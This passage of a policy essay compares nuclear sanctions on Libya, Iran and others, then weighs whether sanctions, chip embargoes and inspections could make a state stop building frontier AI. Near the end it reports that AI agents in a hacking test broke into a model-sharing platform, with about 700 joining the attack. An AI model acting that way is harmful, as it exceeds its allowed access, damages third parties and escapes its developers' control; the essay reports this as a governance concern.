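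The deadlock has continued. By 3 December American warships had turned back 163 commercial vessels, and attacks on shipping in the strait were continuing, according to *Trump says US ‘kicking the hell out of Iran’* (Stephen, 2026). Iran threatened to destroy energy facilities across the region if the United States bombed its own. Trump said on 1 December that he was not looking for any agreement, and three days later that the United States was "waiting" for Iran, without saying for what. He claimed that the blockade had stopped all Iranian oil exports by sea and cost Iran more than $30 billion, but The Jerusalem Post noted in *Donald Trump: US ‘waiting’ on Iran* that nobody had verified those figures. Pakistan has offered to host new talks.

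Iranian state media insist that Washington accept seven conditions and doubt that the US would honour another agreement, as in PressTV's *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington’s biggest dilemma* (2026). Iran's demands in the spring included guarantees against attack, compensation for war damage and recognition of its authority over the Strait of Hormuz.

Inspectors have not seen Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent since June 2025, though they would normally check such material every month. Most of it is probably still under the bombed sites. The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Some centrifuges may also have survived the 2025 war out of inspectors' sight.

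Iran told the agency in November that it could not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about the programme. A government with something to hide would find this excuse convenient, but Iran has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it is not building a bomb, because an inspection report would show Israel and the United States what had survived and where.

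### Squandered or only postponed

On one view, the United States abandoned a bargain that was working. Iran kept to the limits for more than three years, including a year without American sanctions relief. Its breakout time fell from twelve months to less than a week only after the United States left. Had the deal survived, its limits on enrichment levels and on the stockpile would have lasted until January 2031. By then the IAEA would have observed Iran closely for fifteen years, and other governments would have had the same time to negotiate an extension.

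Opponents of the deal reply that it only postponed the problem. Iran kept its centrifuges, its scientists and the right to test better machines, which is why it could enrich uranium to 60 percent less than two years after first exceeding the limits. Snapback would have expired in October 2025 and the cap on centrifuges in January 2026, whatever Trump had done. On this view, the United States would have faced the same crisis in the early 2030s, with a richer Iran and no UN sanctions to restore.

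The order of events supports the first view of what happened. The second view is right that the deal rested on limits Iran could reverse, but Iran would probably not have accepted any others. Trump's later terms also weaken the complaint about expiry dates. He withdrew from a deal whose main limits lasted fifteen years, and after two wars he was ready to accept a fifteen-year suspension, though a stricter one that would have stopped all enrichment. In June 2026 he had not yet obtained it, and inspectors could no longer say where the uranium was.

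## Which conditions mattered in the two cases

Libya and Iran each resisted pressure for years before agreeing, so each state's success can be compared with its earlier failures. A condition that appears in the success but not in the failures may have helped to bring about the agreement. A condition present throughout can't explain the timing, though the agreement may still have needed it. A condition missing from either success wasn't necessary.

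| Condition | Libya before 1999 | Libya in 2003 | Iran, 2005–10 | Iran, 2013–15 | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An export that others could refuse to buy | Oil, but Europe bought it | Oil, and Europe still bought it | Oil, with most buyers still buying | Oil, with buyers cutting back | Helpful |
| A coalition without a large defector | No in the 1980s; yes for the limited UN sanctions | No, but the US held what Libya wanted | Partly: UN sanctions spared oil | Yes | Helpful |
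| A demand short of regime change | No at first; later yes, but Tripoli doubted it | Yes | Officially yes | Yes | Necessary |
| Relief the target believed in | No | Probably | No | Enough to test it | Probably necessary |
| Some assurance against attack | No | Spoken and vague | No American one | Nothing specific | Incidental as a formal promise |
| A domestic group that gained from reopening | Weak until the mid-1990s | Yes | Yes, but divided or out of power | Yes | Helpful |
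| A programme the ruler could do without | Perhaps, though Qaddafi may not have known | Perhaps | Small and growing | No, and Iran kept it | Helpful only for full surrender |
| Compliance that others could verify | Untested | Yes | Yes until 2006, then less | Yes | Necessary for relief |

Libya's record before 1999 is a weak comparison, because the United States had not yet tied its sanctions to nuclear weapons. The years from 1999 to 2002 are a stronger one. By then Washington wanted a change of policy, the UN had suspended its sanctions as promised, and Qaddafi had sided with the reformers. Libya ordered an enrichment plant anyway, so those three conditions together were not enough. By December 2003 Libya had also settled the Lockerbie case, seen the invasion of Iraq and learned that Western intelligence had penetrated its supplier's network.

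### Oil buyers and coalitions

Both governments relied on oil revenue in every period, so that reliance can't explain why they agreed when they did. Iran's situation changed in 2012, when customers began buying much less of its oil. But its exports fell further in 2019 without producing an agreement, and Libya disarmed while European refineries were buying its crude. Buyers' refusal gave Iran's opponents more leverage, but such a refusal was neither necessary in general nor sufficient for an agreement.

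A broad coalition seems to have mattered more for Iran than for Libya. By 2003 the United States was almost alone in keeping comprehensive sanctions on Libya, but it didn't need partners because it controlled what Libya still wanted. Iran could replace one oil customer with another, so pressure on it worked only if Europe and the big Asian buyers cut their purchases together. The breadth of a coalition therefore matters less than whether anyone outside it can supply what its members withhold. Libya also had no obvious replacement for A. Q. Khan as a supplier of centrifuges.

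### What the target had to give up

Neither bargain required the ruler to leave office. Letting the ruler stay seems necessary for a deal almost by definition, and Iraq's experience suggests that the target must also believe the demand is limited.

After the Gulf War of 1991 the UN demanded that Iraq give up its banned weapons. Iraq destroyed its programme and admitted inspectors, but it confessed only to what it thought they already knew. Using Iraqi recordings and documents that American forces captured in 2003, Pauly shows that Saddam Hussein's circle gradually concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, quote the minister Tariq Aziz telling UN inspectors that, whether or not Iraq complied, "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again". Aziz had an obvious reason to say this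 to inspectors, but Saddam privately told his advisers much the same. In 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy, and Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors that year.

How much the ruler valued the programme mattered less than one might expect. Iran had less to give up in 2005, when it had few centrifuges, than in 2013, when it had about 19,000. But it was easier to persuade in 2013 because the later deal let it keep enriching. The ruler's attachment to the programme probably matters more when the coercer wants the ruler to give up all of it, as in Libya.

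South Africa is the clearest case of a state surrendering weapons it no longer wanted. It built six bombs despite sanctions, then dismantled them as apartheid ended. Pauly thinks its leaders' racist wish to keep the weapons from a Black-majority government is enough to explain the dismantling. Someone who looked only at the outcome would wrongly credit sanctions. From 1989 to 1993, South Africa's leaders also hid the history of the weapons from the IAEA, so even a state that has disarmed may not disclose its past program.

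### Relief, protection and proof

Of the conditions that varied, the target's belief that it would get sanctions relief best matched the outcomes. Libya had seen the Security Council suspend and then lift its sanctions after the Lockerbie concessions. Iran tested American promises through the limited interim deal of November 2013. Iran had less reason to expect lasting relief in the talks that failed in 2005 and 2022. The Europeans could not lift American sanctions in 2005, and by 2022 Washington had already restored them once.

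This argument risks becoming circular, because historians often infer what a government believed from what it then did. The Iraqi recordings help avoid this problem because they show what Iraq's leaders thought before anyone knew how the dispute would end. Iran's partial retreat in 2003, which Pauly attributes to threats alone, is the hardest case for the argument. He reasonably allows that a severe enough threat can make up for weak assurance, but this makes the theory harder to disprove, since it can explain any concession made with little assurance.

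Washington spent little effort on reassurance in 2003. When asked what Iran should learn from the invasion of Iraq, a senior Bush administration official answered, "Take a number." Pauly points out that this threat had no conditions, so it gave Iran no way to avoid punishment. He also counted the threats and coercive assurances in American National Security Strategy documents since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

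Neither agreement needed a formal promise not to attack. Libya disarmed on spoken assurances, and Iran got no specific assurance in 2015. Both governments still worried about being attacked, so although the form of the promise may not matter, a target has to think that complying will leave it no more likely to be attacked than refusing would.

Domestic politics affected how quickly each agreement was reached more than whether the government sought one. Reformers already had influence in Tripoli when Libya was making its largest nuclear purchases, and Iran's secret talks began under a hard-line president. A group that gains from reopening can help a ruler justify a deal, but the ruler must still want one.

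Inspection does little to explain the timing, because the IAEA was already working in Iran under the suspension of 2003 to 2005. It matters because a government that cannot confirm a concession has little reason to offer anything in return. Verification also depends on how much doubt the coercing government will tolerate. The IAEA closed Libya's file although it could not confirm several Libyan claims. Iraq had destroyed its programme but could not prove that nothing was left, and the United States was unwilling to accept that uncertainty.

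### What two cases cannot show

Eight conditions that can each be present or absent make 256 possible combinations, but Libya and Iran together provide perhaps ten distinct episodes. Many of the conditions also changed at once. Iran's oil revenue, the American offer and Iran's president all changed between mid-2012 and late 2013, so we cannot observe what effect any one of these changes would have had alone.

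Finding a condition in both successes is weak evidence that success requires it. Suppose 70 percent of such disputes have some feature that makes no difference to the result. Two successes picked at random would both have it 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so a researcher who looked only at those two would have about an even chance of mistaking it for a requirement.

The choice of cases adds another bias. Disputes that end in talks leave agreements, memoirs and former negotiators with a record to defend. Pauly notes that people were willing to discuss the Iran deal with him because they wanted to defend or attack it. A government that quietly drops the idea of building a bomb after a warning from Washington leaves much less to study, but sanctions may work best on such governments.

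### The states that never started

The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that lists of imposed sanctions leave out the main successes of sanctions policy. Leaders consider the likely penalty before they start a weapons programme. Those who have a lot to lose and believe the threat don't start one, so the United States never has to punish them. It therefore imposes sanctions mostly on governments that expected them and went ahead anyway.

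A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 40 governments are tempted to build a bomb, and 30 of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 27 of those 30. The other 13 governments start programmes, the United States sanctions them all, and two give up. The visible success rate is 2 in 13, or 15 percent, but the policy has stopped 29 of the 40.

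Miller tested the argument using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and a new data set of American sanctions over nuclear weapons. He measured dependence on the United States by trade, aid and the presence of American troops. He split the period at the late 1970s, when new laws made the threat of sanctions believable by requiring the American government to punish states that took certain steps towards a bomb. After the laws passed, dependent states were less likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons.

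In *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Matthew Fuhrmann reviews Miller's later book on the subject and reports its finding that sanctions imposed on programmes already under way succeeded in 3 of 22 cases, or 14 percent. That is far below Pauly's 71 percent, but Pauly's count also covers military threats and temporary concessions, so the two figures measure different things.

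The reviewers found the deterrent effect persuasive but doubted that anyone could separate it from other causes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and in the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology began coordinating their controls. Either might have discouraged new programmes at about the same time as the American laws. Miller answers that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, with the treaty already in force. Export controls should have restrained America's opponents as well as its friends, yet several countries have started programmes since the late 1970s, none of them firmly aligned with the United States.

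This is good evidence that dependence matters, though the threat was never consistent. Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer, points out that Washington tolerated Pakistan's programme in the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States has not had to sanction a partner's government for pursuing nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998, so the threat has long gone untested on friendly governments.

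Libya and Iran were therefore unusual targets. Libya revived its programme in 1995 and Iran decided to build weapons around 1999, when both were already under heavy American sanctions and had little American trade left to lose. A state more dependent on American trade may change course under weaker sanctions or for smaller inducements than they did. But a state that has already defied a credible threat probably resembles Libya and Iran more than it resembles the states that the threat deterred.

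### Taiwan and South Korea

The best evidence against the claim that sanctions work only alongside inducements comes from two American partners. South Korea began secret weapons work in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of troops, and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 American officials pressed South Korea to cancel the purchase, warning that it could lose finance and technology for its power reactors and damage the alliance. South Korea cancelled in January 1976.

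Later that year, Taiwan promised the United States that it would not extract plutonium, but it resumed secret work. In 1988 one of its senior nuclear scientists, a CIA informant, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan close the research reactor at the centre of the programme. The United States had by then ended its formal defence treaty with Taiwan but was still selling it arms.

Neither government got a large new reward comparable to the trade package Europe offered Iran in 2005. They gave way to avoid losing things they already had. Both had started their nuclear programs before the American laws of the late 1970s, so on Miller's account they had underestimated the chance of punishment, and they changed course once they saw the threat was real. These cases are strong evidence against the strict version of the claim, which says the target needs some new benefit.

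A defender of the claim could reply that American protection was a large inducement. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, says that Washington has generally managed its allies' interest in nuclear weapons through "a combination of coercion and reassurance". But if every existing benefit counts as an inducement, every threat to withdraw a benefit involves an inducement, and no case could contradict the claim.

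A more useful question is whether each government believed the benefits would continue if it complied. In the same roundtable, Julia Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed the American threats in the 1970s but continued its nuclear work because it expected the United States to abandon it whether or not it complied. If so, Taiwan's problem was the one Pauly describes. South Koreans had doubts too. In 1977, while President Jimmy Carter was planning to withdraw American ground troops, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that Washington give his country the same nuclear protection it gave Japan. The ambassador was baffled because South Korea already had that protection.

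Quiet pressure can still be difficult. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, compares South Korea with Pakistan, Brazil and the Shah's Iran in the 1970s and argues that optimism about America's ability to dissuade countries is misplaced. Taiwan's relapse supports this caution, since Washington needed a spy inside the programme as well as leverage.

The United States also had an unusual kind of leverage. South Korea relied on American troops against an enemy just across its border, and its plans for nuclear power gave Washington further leverage. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that states with nuclear power programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons, partly because such programmes attract monitoring and make states more vulnerable to sanctions.

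### Whether sanctions need inducements

Iraq is a second counter-example to the strict claim, at least for a few years. Its government destroyed its weapons programme in the early 1990s under sanctions and the threat of further attack, and was offered no inducement, only an end to the sanctions. Iraq had just lost a war, so sanctions were not the only cause. Its cooperation broke down as its leaders stopped expecting the sanctions to end.

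Rupal Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) makes the strongest case for adding rewards to sanctions. It compares countries that started towards a bomb and then stopped, and finds that countries are most likely to reverse course when other governments threaten sanctions and also offer rewards that let the leader save face at home. It adds that this combination works especially well when military force remains possible. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, Mehta wants the United States to make nuclear weapons harder to acquire and nuclear programmes easier to give up.

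"Most likely" is a weaker claim than "only". The same pattern could also arise because governments tend to offer rewards once the target seems ready to settle, so rewards may accompany agreements that were already close. Face-saving does fit both main cases, however. Qaddafi worried about appearing to obey Washington and Iran insisted on keeping some enrichment, and neither concern took much money to address.

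Inducements also have a credibility problem. In the roundtable, Andrew Coe argues that American offers failed to stop the French and Pakistani programmes because both governments expected to get the benefits whether or not they stopped. Like a punishment, a reward has no influence if it will come regardless. Coe thinks rewards should work as well as sanctions when they are generous and the target believes they depend on what it does. Miller accepts that inducements mattered in Iran's case and that a stronger alliance might have swayed Pakistan.

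On this evidence, sanctions can work without inducements, if an inducement means a new benefit rather than an end to punishment. But they rarely win a lasting concession unless the target expects compliance to end the punishment. New benefits can't make up for a promise of relief that the target doesn't believe, though they can make a bargain more attractive. They may be most useful with a target like Iran, which had learned to live with sanctions and had a valuable programme to give up.

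### An experiment on power and restraint

An experiment can separate the effect of a coercer's strength from that of its reputation, which historical cases can't do. In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government on how to reply to a Chinese demand in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatened to harass American forces in the region if it refused.

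The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept an earlier agreement to divide another group of islands with Vietnam, and others that it had later pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, how likely it was to cause trouble even if the United States gave in, and how firmly the United States should resist.

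| Change in the story | Belief in China's threat (5-point scale) | Belief in China's assurance (5-point scale) | Will to resist (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Strength made China's threat more believable and its assurance less believable, as Pauly's assurance dilemma predicts. But the effect on the threat was about twice as large, so on balance a stronger China was more likely to get its way. A record of restraint raised trust in the assurance without weakening the threat, and made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

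The result qualifies the idea that American strength is a handicap. Cebul and colleagues note that the typical respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for extra strength to make the threat more credible. If a target is already sure that the coercer can and will punish it, more strength may add little to the threat and still make the coercer's assurances less credible. That seems closer to how Iran saw the United States after 2018.

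The experiment's subjects were ordinary citizens of a superpower responding to hypothetical military harassment, while Qaddafi and Khamenei were autocrats facing real sanctions and possible overthrow. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. Still, it suggests that breaking one agreement makes the next target harder to persuade, even when the broken agreement was with someone else.

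### Reaching a bargain and keeping one

Reaching an agreement depends mostly on conditions at the time it is made. The target state must find its situation bad enough to want a deal, the demand tolerable and the promised relief believable. Keeping the agreement depends on what both sides want years later, when the government that promised relief may have left office.

Nicholas Miller considers American promises the weak point in such deals. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), he lists Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran as states that the United States punished after they had limited their nuclear programmes. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years under a 1994 agreement, while Washington repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised. North Korea then began enriching uranium in secret, which violated at least the spirit of the deal, and the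 agreement collapsed in 2002. Both sides shared the blame, but a government considering these four cases would find little encouragement to disarm.

Miller proposes giving Congress more say in such agreements, making sanctions relief faster and more useful, and putting nuclear aims ahead of other disputes. Congress's review of the Iran deal was a version of the first idea, but Congress failed to block the deal rather than supporting it. To make relief more useful, he suggests government export credits and clearer rules about which business is legal. These might have drawn more companies into Iran in 2016, but they would have done little after 2018, when even European public lenders feared American sanctions.

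Some of the choices that made agreement possible also made it fragile. Limiting the 2015 talks to the nuclear programme removed disputes that could have blocked a deal, but it left Iran's missiles and armed allies as reasons to abandon the deal later. Obama avoided a Senate vote, which let him conclude the agreement but also made it easy for Trump to leave. In Libya, secrecy kept opponents away from the talks, but it also meant that by 2011 few people in Washington had any stake in the promises made.

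The target's ability to reverse its concessions also matters. Libya shipped its equipment abroad, so it had no way to respond if the other side broke its promises. That made its disarmament durable but left its government exposed. Iran kept its centrifuges, so it could respond if the United States withdrew. This gave the United States a reason to stay in the deal, but it also allowed the nuclear limits to collapse after the United States left.

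The interim agreement of November 2013 came closest to balancing these risks. Because each side could quickly reverse its concessions, neither could safely cheat. The agreement held through several renewals until the larger deal replaced it. But its stakes were small, and both governments had a reason to comply while they were negotiating for something better.

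## Whether sanctions could press a state to stop building frontier AI

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits frontier AI and no coalition exists to punish a state for building it, so sanctions against an AI programme remain hypothetical.

Governments have so far only discussed an agreement. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged them to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

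Two weeks earlier, France had hosted the signing of the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists as signatories nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promise to have ways of shutting down their models, but no signatory promises to stop building AI. The United States and China did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

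### How two proposals would treat a state that stays out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Members would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared building open to inspectors.

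Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a state that stayed out of the agreement, and would need permission to sell it other advanced chips. The state could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the draft's commentary suggests that members could end this too. If there were credible evidence that the state was working towards superintelligence, members would usually begin with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A member that withdrew would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and would then face the same treatment.

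The United States and China would run the treaty through a council that acts only by consensus, so each could block a surprise inspection of its own sites or a ruling against itself. The snapback provision in the Iran deal was designed to prevent this kind of veto. Other members could act against either superpower only on their own, without the council's approval.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. They want superpowers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance, first by hacking and, in the extreme, by striking data centres. For "rogue actors", which include small pariah states as well as terrorists, they propose tracking every advanced chip and stopping smugglers. They give economic sanctions almost no role, and they barely discuss middle powers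 that have their own AI programmes but are not rogue actors.

Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet worm and the bombing of June 2025 as precedents for the penalties they propose. They acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can take such steps, not that they will work. Iran's case supports this caution, because inspectors have not seen the country's most highly enriched uranium since the bombing.

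### A middle power that imports its chips

A country with good engineers and a few large data centres, but no advanced chip factory, would depend on foreign suppliers even more than Libya did. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the main processors for AI chips, and three companies make the specialised memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that nobody could now build a secret factory capable of making frontier chips. A. Q. Khan tried to sell Libya the means to make centrifuges, but a smuggler could sell this country only finished chips, not the means to make them.

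An embargo would work slowly, because it would not affect the chips the country already had. According to Scher and colleagues, AI chips usually last only a few years, so the country's computing power would run down much as Libya's oil industry did without American parts. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews their permission to run. Suppliers could then cut off a state at once, but Scher and colleagues think owners could probably get around the security features of current chips.

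The embargo would also need both the United States and China. If either sold the country chips, most of the pressure would disappear, as happened when small Chinese refineries began buying Iran's oil. Scher and colleagues assume that the two superpowers would lead the coalition together, but admit that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to do so. They still seem far from doing so. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. While the two compete for influence, each has a reason to supply a country that the other is punishing.

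Inside the country, companies and universities that rely on foreign AI services would be hurt by isolation and might press the government to settle. But a national AI company might gain, because an embargo would remove its foreign competitors. The government could present the demand to stop building frontier AI as an attempt to keep the country poor. At the Barbados summit, the host prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should have the chance to build and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua. Iran has long made a similar argument about uranium enrichment.

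Even so, the programme would probably be worth less to such a government than enrichment was to Iran, because the country could rent most of the everyday benefits of AI from abroad. The exception is any capability the leading companies won't sell. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because it was so good at hacking. A government that wanted such a model for its intelligence service, or to find security holes in its own networks before attackers did, would have a reason to build one.

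South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up their nuclear weapons work to keep American support, are closer precedents for this kind of state than Libya or Iran. But each depended on a single patron with a strong interest in stopping it.

### The United States or China

American AI companies also rely on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. A few small countries could in principle cut them off, but those countries need the United States more than it needs any one of them. Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies obeyed American law even though their own governments told them not to.

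China is more exposed, but its opponents have already used some of their leverage. Scher and colleagues note that, despite American export controls, China has an emerging domestic supply chain that makes some notable AI chips. Nicholas Miller's argument about nuclear sanctions applies here, since a state that has already lost access to something has less to fear from a threat to withhold it. Like the United States, China can veto UN sanctions against itself.

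In the American AI industry, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose one, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September, Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. No one running Libya's or Iran's programme publicly asked to slow it down. But foreign sanctions might weaken the Americans who want restraint, because their opponents could call any slowdown a surrender.

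The greatest obstacle is how much AI is worth to these two governments. An AI programme produces useful results throughout its development, whereas a nuclear weapons programme produces little of use until it is nearly finished. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American GDP. Four American technology companies plan to spend up to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, equal to more than 2 percent of GDP, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

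Results from 2026 suggest what a government would give up by stopping. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch (2026). Such mathematics may have little direct military use, but the same ability can be used to attack cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. An intelligence service would value that ability highly, especially if its rivals did not have it.

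AI's hacking ability is valuable too, but it also gives governments a reason for restraint. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluator METR (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Governments might want such agents as weapons, or they might worry that developers cannot control them. Scher and colleagues are counting on the second reaction, because they believe that leaders who understood the danger would want to stop. Those leaders could come to see the programme as worse than having none, and nobody would need to punish them to make them stop. No government has yet accepted limits on that basis.

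Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states threaten sabotage where sanctions are too weak. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if states learn to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, missiles will be the only threat left, and that threat could lead to nuclear war. Sabotage might therefore work while projects are easy to damage, but it gives both superpowers a reason to protect them.

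### What a state could hand over

Libya's disarmament involved physical objects that people could count, seal and fly to Tennessee. An AI programme also includes physical objects, but much of its value lies in files and in what people know.

| | Nuclear programme | Frontier AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Centrifuges: inspectors can count and remove them | Chips: inspectors can count, remove or switch them off |
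| Sites | Enrichment plants, some of them secret | Data centres: large ones are visible, small ones look like other buildings |
| Product | Enriched uranium: a state can ship it out or dilute it | Model weights: a state can delete them, but nobody can prove that no copy remains |
| Knowledge | Stays with the scientists | Stays with the researchers, and much of it is public |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The largest models have trillions of them, according to Scher and colleagues. At one byte each, a trillion weights would fit on a portable drive. Developers have published the weights of many powerful models, and nobody can take those back. But a state still needs chips to run a model, and many more to train a better one, so most verification proposals focus on chips.

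Inspectors would have to check the data centres a state declared and also find any it had hidden. In Iraq, the IAEA was much better at checking declared nuclear sites than at finding hidden ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check the use of thousands of chips over several months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. These three could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work if employees were loyal or frightened. A determined state could probably defeat the technical methods until researchers have developed them much further.

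Human inspectors could fill part of the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues would station inspectors at declared sites and switch off any chips whose use they could not verify. Their draft also requires a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours, whereas the Iran deal allowed up to 24 days. Speed matters more for AI because a state can copy a file much faster than it can clean up a laboratory.

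Finding hidden data centres is harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten think it is the part of enforcement that would fail first as smaller clusters become dangerous. They cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to locate the buildings holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The count understates what governments could find, because Epoch looked only for large sites. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

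Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would take two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 calculations. At the same rate, 10,000 would take about 28 hours, and 1,000 would take 12 days. A site small enough for satellites to miss could therefore break the treaty before other states had met to discuss it. Companies use much more computing power to train frontier models, so a hidden site of this size is a greater problem for a strict treaty than for one that limits only the largest models.

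### How denied capability leaks

Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, gives a state another way to obtain AI capability that others are trying to withhold. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anyone who can use the stronger model, directly or through a false account, can collect its answers. Nuclear power has no equivalent, because buying electricity from a reactor does not help the customer enrich uranium.

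Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. An American official in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) calls it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. The American government has an interest in blaming copying, since the alternative is that its export controls have worked less well than it hoped.

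Even on the American account, distillation helps a country follow the leaders more than overtake them, and it still requires chips. Distillation would be a serious problem for an embargo on a middle power while American and Chinese companies kept improving their models and selling access to them. If those companies stopped, the country would have no stronger models to copy.

### Pressure and value in numbers

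Without an offer, the simple model used for Libya and Iran shows what pressure could do alone. The pressure is (q_d − q_c)S, where S is the penalty, q_d is the probability of the penalty if the state refuses, and q_c is the probability if it complies. The state gives way if the pressure exceeds V, the value of the programme. The numbers are again only illustrations.

| Situation | S | q_d | q_c | Pressure | V | Outcome |
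|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle power, all chip suppliers cooperate | 12 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 5 | Complies |
| Middle power, one large supplier defects | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 5 | Refuses |
| Middle power, able to hide its data centres | 12 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 5 | Refuses |
| United States or China | 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 20 | Refuses |
| United States or China, with a certain penalty and perfect assurance | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | Refuses |

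The middle power agrees to stop only if the coalition holds together and inspectors can find its data centres. The result also depends on how much it values the programme, so a government that saw AI as its only protection against a stronger neighbour might refuse even in the first row.

No plausible adjustment is enough for a superpower. With q_d at 0.4 and q_c at 0.3, the penalty would have to exceed 200 to outweigh a programme worth 20, and a penalty that large would not be a sanction in any ordinary sense. Reducing V would be more useful. Much of AI's value to Washington and Beijing probably comes from each government's fear that the other will get ahead. Baker and colleagues point out that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same. If both stopped and each could check that the other had, V could fall a long way, but that would be an arms control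 agreement between equals and would not depend on sanctions.

### The case for optimism about chips

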